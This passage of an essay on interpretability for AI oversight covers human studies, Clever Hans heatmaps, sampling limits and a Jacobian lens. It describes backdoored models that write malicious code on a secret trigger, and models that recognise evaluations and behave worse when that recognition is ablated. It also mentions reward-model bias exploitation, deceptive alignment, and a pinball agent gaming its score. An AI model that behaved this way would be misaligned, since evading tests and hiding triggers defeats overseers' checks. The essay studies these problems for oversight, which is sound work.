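*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) requires this and calls it "bounded factivity", truth within explicitly stated limits. (This is not the Oh who worked with Schuler.) A statement about GPT-2 that meets the requirement might be "On prompts of this type that the model answers correctly, these heads give the same answer more than 99% of the time under mean ablation." Because the statement covers only correct answers, an overseer can see not to use the circuit to explain a mistake.

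Oh also compares networks with human experts. Studies of where experts direct their attention show that it often differs from the reasons they report, yet we accept their judgment because it has proved reliable. This is a good argument for relying on a network with a good record, but a weaker one for relying on the explanation. If a doctor's diagnoses are usually right but the stated reasons are made up, patients can reasonably accept the diagnoses but can't use the reasons to work out when the doctor will be wrong.

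### Do people do better when they can see how a model works?

If understanding is a skill, we can test for it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. This model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds the results. Its formula is an exact, global account that fits on a few lines, and no one can offer such an account for a language model.

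In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 participants online and randomly divided them into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. Each of the other four saw a model with either two or eight features, its formula either visible or hidden. The models' rounded predictions were identical for every apartment, so any difference between these four groups had to come from how the model looked.

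After ten practice apartments, each participant judged twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the formula with two features guessed the model's predictions best.
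- **Following good advice.** On ordinary apartments, these people did not follow the model significantly more than the others did, although their own estimates were less accurate than the model's.
- **Noticing errors.** On the two unusual apartments, people who could see a formula corrected the model's mistakes less than people who couldn't.

The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and gave much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who could see the model's formula then corrected its mistakes better than participants who could see the formula in the first two experiments.

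The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In a later, unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight features and their numbers did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices.

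An account can therefore help people predict what a model will do while making them worse at noticing its mistakes. People had to think about apartments to see that the model overvalued an extra bathroom, and reading the formula may have kept them from doing so. The participants were members of the public paid $2.50 for a short task, and trained auditors may do better, but auditors of a language model also have far more than eight numbers to read.

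### Reconstructing one incident

An exact local account suits reconstructing a single incident better than it suits any of an overseer's other four jobs. The investigator has only one output to explain, so a slow method is acceptable. The account's terms also add up to the whole output, so the cause can't lie in a part that the account leaves out.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs with excellent accuracy. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to give each pixel a score, and the scores added up to the classifier's output. They displayed the scores as a heatmap, in which the brightest areas contributed most. For one picture of a horse, the brightest area was the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag naming the photograph's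 source.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

The scores alone did not prove that the tag mattered. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that models can have the same complete scores and still respond to a change in opposite ways. Here, the heatmap suggested what to change, and the experiments showed what the change did. It also helped that people could take in the heatmap at a glance, which they can't do with Golden's matrices.

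Global abstractions help with single incidents by giving investigators terms for what they find. The Jacobian lens is an average over a thousand prompts, but an investigator can apply it to one transcript. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious internet search results. The lens showed that the model had internally flagged them as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to give a model instructions. If the model had then obeyed the planted text, investigators would have known that it did so despite detecting the injection, a problem that needs a different fix from a failure to detect it.

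### From many single cases to a recurring flaw

One heatmap can't show whether a classifier relies on source tags often or just once. Examining heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one class, such as horses.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the heatmaps that look alike.
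3. Have a person look at examples from each group and decide what the classifier is responding to.

For horses, the analysis found four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another, to wooden hurdles and other things associated with riding. The other two contained source tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, but nobody had noticed this in the dataset of 9,963 images. Accuracy on test images couldn't reveal the problem because the test images had tags too.

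The researchers also trained a neural network on the same dataset. For horses, it sensibly responded to the horse and rider, and the researchers found nothing wrong when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. The clustering then revealed an unexpected group of aeroplane pictures in which the network was responding to the padding that software adds to make pictures square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing how the software padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output.

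The tags later misled a different kind of model too. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a detector to treat pictures of horses as anomalies among ordinary pictures. The detector's heatmaps highlighted the tags, along with bars, grids and fences.

Clustering works here because it separates strategies that averaging would mix. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse, some by the sails and some by the bow. The average heatmap shows only that the middle of the picture matters. The Jacobian lens has a similar weakness, and it improved when Ayonrinde and Lindsey computed a separate Jacobian for each cluster of activations.

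Golden suggests a similar project for language models, computing the detached Jacobian for many predictions in a dataset and looking for patterns of meaning across them. In the journal version of the paper, Golden calls this a "difficult but tractable" problem. One advantage is that all of a model's maps use the same input and output spaces, so software can compare their directions. We can't compare sentences position by position as we can with pictures, because the third word of one sentence has nothing to do with the third word of another.

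The trial with 100 short phrases suggests what such a project might find. Besides the 21 phrases where Llama and Qwen produced similar common words, Golden counts 14 where their secondary directions differed strongly in style. For "Should take", Llama's words included "discipline" and "responsibility", and Qwen's included "refuge". Golden concludes that Llama explores more abstract ideas and Qwen more direct ones. The only evidence for this is the word lists. Golden did not test the pattern by changing something and checking the result, the way Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari.

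The amount of data is a serious but manageable problem. The map for an eight-token sentence takes up about 300 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so maps for 100,000 such sentences would fill about 30 terabytes. Keeping only the strongest direction for each token reduces the map from 75 million numbers per sentence to about 49,000, but the account is no longer exact.

### What a sample can't cover

Finding the source tags was easy in one respect, because they were common. A random sample of 20 horse pictures has a 99% chance of including at least one tag. Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of missing it in *n* random prompts is

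(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a behaviour occurs once in a million prompts, a sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example, we would need about three million prompts. At 10 seconds per map, computing the maps would take one processor almost a year, or a thousand processors about eight hours. A single example also wouldn't form a cluster, so the sorting might treat it as noise.

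More processors won't help if the sample comes from the wrong population. Suppose someone has trained a model to write malicious code only when a prompt contains a secret phrase of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>25</sup> such phrases, and ordinary text may never contain the right one, in which case every map in the sample would be an exact account of harmless behaviour.

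Features and circuits have the same problem, because researchers also find them by running a model on a sample of texts. But one advantage is that an overseer could monitor a feature without knowing the secret phrase. For example, a sparse autoencoder might learn a feature for malicious code from ordinary security discussions, and that feature might also become active when the phrase appears. Monitoring it would fail if the model handled the secret case through directions that the autoencoder had not learned.

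Only an account that follows from the weights can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. For example, Hein and colleagues proved a theorem about ReLU networks that predicts overconfidence on untested inputs. Nobody has a comparable theorem about when a large language model will write malicious code.

### Predicting new cases and choosing a repair

"The classifier treats a source tag as a sign of a horse" is a one-sentence global abstraction. It leaves out nearly everything the classifier computes, but people could use it to predict correctly how the classifier would label the Ferrari image. They could not have made that prediction from any single heatmap. The exact local accounts were useful for prediction because they led people to this general statement.

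Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people. Its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and kept scoring. From this strategy, which was not visible in the network's high score, the researchers predicted that the network would do well only until someone updated the game to penalise so much nudging.

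To choose a repair, an overseer has to know which changes are possible and what they would do. An exact map is a poor guide because it isn't part of the network. To change one entry of the matrix for "The bridge out of Marin is the", an engineer has to edit the weights, which also changes the maps for other sentences. An overseer who knows the general finding about source tags can see possible repairs, such as cropping the tags out of the training pictures or adding them to pictures of every class.

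*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how a global account of a language model led to a repair. Results from the Jacobian lens had suggested that the model reasons using representations of things it might later say. If so, changing what the model would say in some situation should also change how it reasons there. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the original, uninterrupted situations measurably improved, although they had not trained that behaviour directly.

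They then tested whether the repair worked for the expected reason. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted the model. Ablating their representations largely reversed the improvement. This is much better evidence than the change in behaviour alone, which might have been a side effect of the extra training. It still doesn't guarantee that the repair holds in situations unlike those tested.

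### Justifying permission to deploy

The people who permit a system's use have to give reasons to others. Fleisher considers a bank that tells an applicant it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. The bank has properly justified the refusal only if income really drove the decision and the applicant is in a position to understand the explanation. A complete list of a network's calculations would not be a proper justification, because the applicant could not understand it, and neither would a misleading surrogate, however clear, because the explanation it gave would be false.

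Fleisher adds that a good account can show that a decision has no acceptable justification. If the loan model relied heavily on the applicant's race, the correct explanation would be a reason to overturn the decision.

An overseer deciding whether to approve a whole system for deployment needs evidence about how it will behave in many future cases. Developers get most of this evidence by testing the system's behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but does not. A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being tested.

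Anthropic's researchers used the Jacobian lens in alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves in situations that might prompt harmful behaviour. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output did not mention them. It sometimes also showed "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers interpret as the model recognising an evaluation. When they ablated those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before.

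This is useful to someone deciding on deployment, because it means good results in such evaluations are weaker evidence than they seem. But the ablation suppresses directions tied to particular words, so it may also make the model less likely to write "this is fictional". Because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, leaving out that sentence could change what the model does next, even if its internal representation of the situation stayed the same.

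The researchers also examined two models that had learned to misbehave in training. One tried to satisfy biases in the reward models used to train it, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers could compare these words with a flaw they already knew about. An auditor of an ordinary model has no known flaw to compare them with, and has to decide whether "trick" indicates a hidden plan or a conversation about card games.

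A reading without suspicious words is even harder to interpret. The researchers say the lens captures the model's internal workspace only approximately and incompletely, so the absence of "trick" doesn't show that the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with failures that behavioural tests miss.

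An exact local account can't provide this kind of general assurance, but it could support the approval of a single decision. An official reviewing a refused loan, for example, needs reasons for that case only. If a linear model scored the application, the exact contributions of income, debt and age are few and easy to check, and they show how the decision would have changed if the applicant's income had been higher. The contributions are still exact for a language model, but they don't show what a higher income would have changed.

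### Would an automated reader be enough?

A computer program can easily read 75 million numbers. Spectral relevance analysis already used software to compare the heatmaps, and AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. If an AI system could read millions of exact maps and report what it found, the maps' length would no longer be a good reason to prefer circuits and features.

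But the maps don't contain the reasons for the frozen values, so even a powerful reader couldn't find those reasons there. It would also need the weights, and with those it could run the model on any input, so the maps would be only one of many things it could examine.

People would also still have to decide what counts as a flaw. The software in the horse study sorted the heatmaps into four groups without human help, but the grouping didn't show that a source tag is a bad reason to call something a horse. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* points out that a model can't learn this either, because the tags do help it in training. The hurdles are a harder case because horses often do appear near them. Some users might accept hurdles as a useful clue, while others would not want a classifier that might mistake an empty showjumping course for a horse.

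Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to a prophecy from an oracle. We can believe the prophecy only for outside reasons, such as the oracle's record. An automated reader that reports "This model is safe" puts the overseer in the same position. A good record may be enough to justify relying on the reader to find flaws or choose repairs, because people can check whether each flaw is real and each repair works. A record of correctly declaring models safe is harder to build, because a hidden flaw may go unnoticed for a long time. If the reader and the model it examines had similar training, they may also share the flaw.

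An automated reader would be easier to trust if it gave people short claims to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed a clustering algorithm to find that their network relied on padding, but they could check the result by padding the pictures differently. In the experiments with apartment prices, a formula made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes, but a note saying that an apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage. For many overseers, the most helpful output from an automated reader may therefore be a list of cases to look at and changes to try.

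A short claim may not always be available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability research depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They also note that networks sometimes just memorise answers or combine many unreliable rules of thumb. If the conjecture is false for some important behaviour, an automated reader might predict that behaviour accurately without producing an explanation that a person could understand. An overseer could then use the predictions as warnings, but would have to justify deployment by the reader's track record instead of an explanation of the model.
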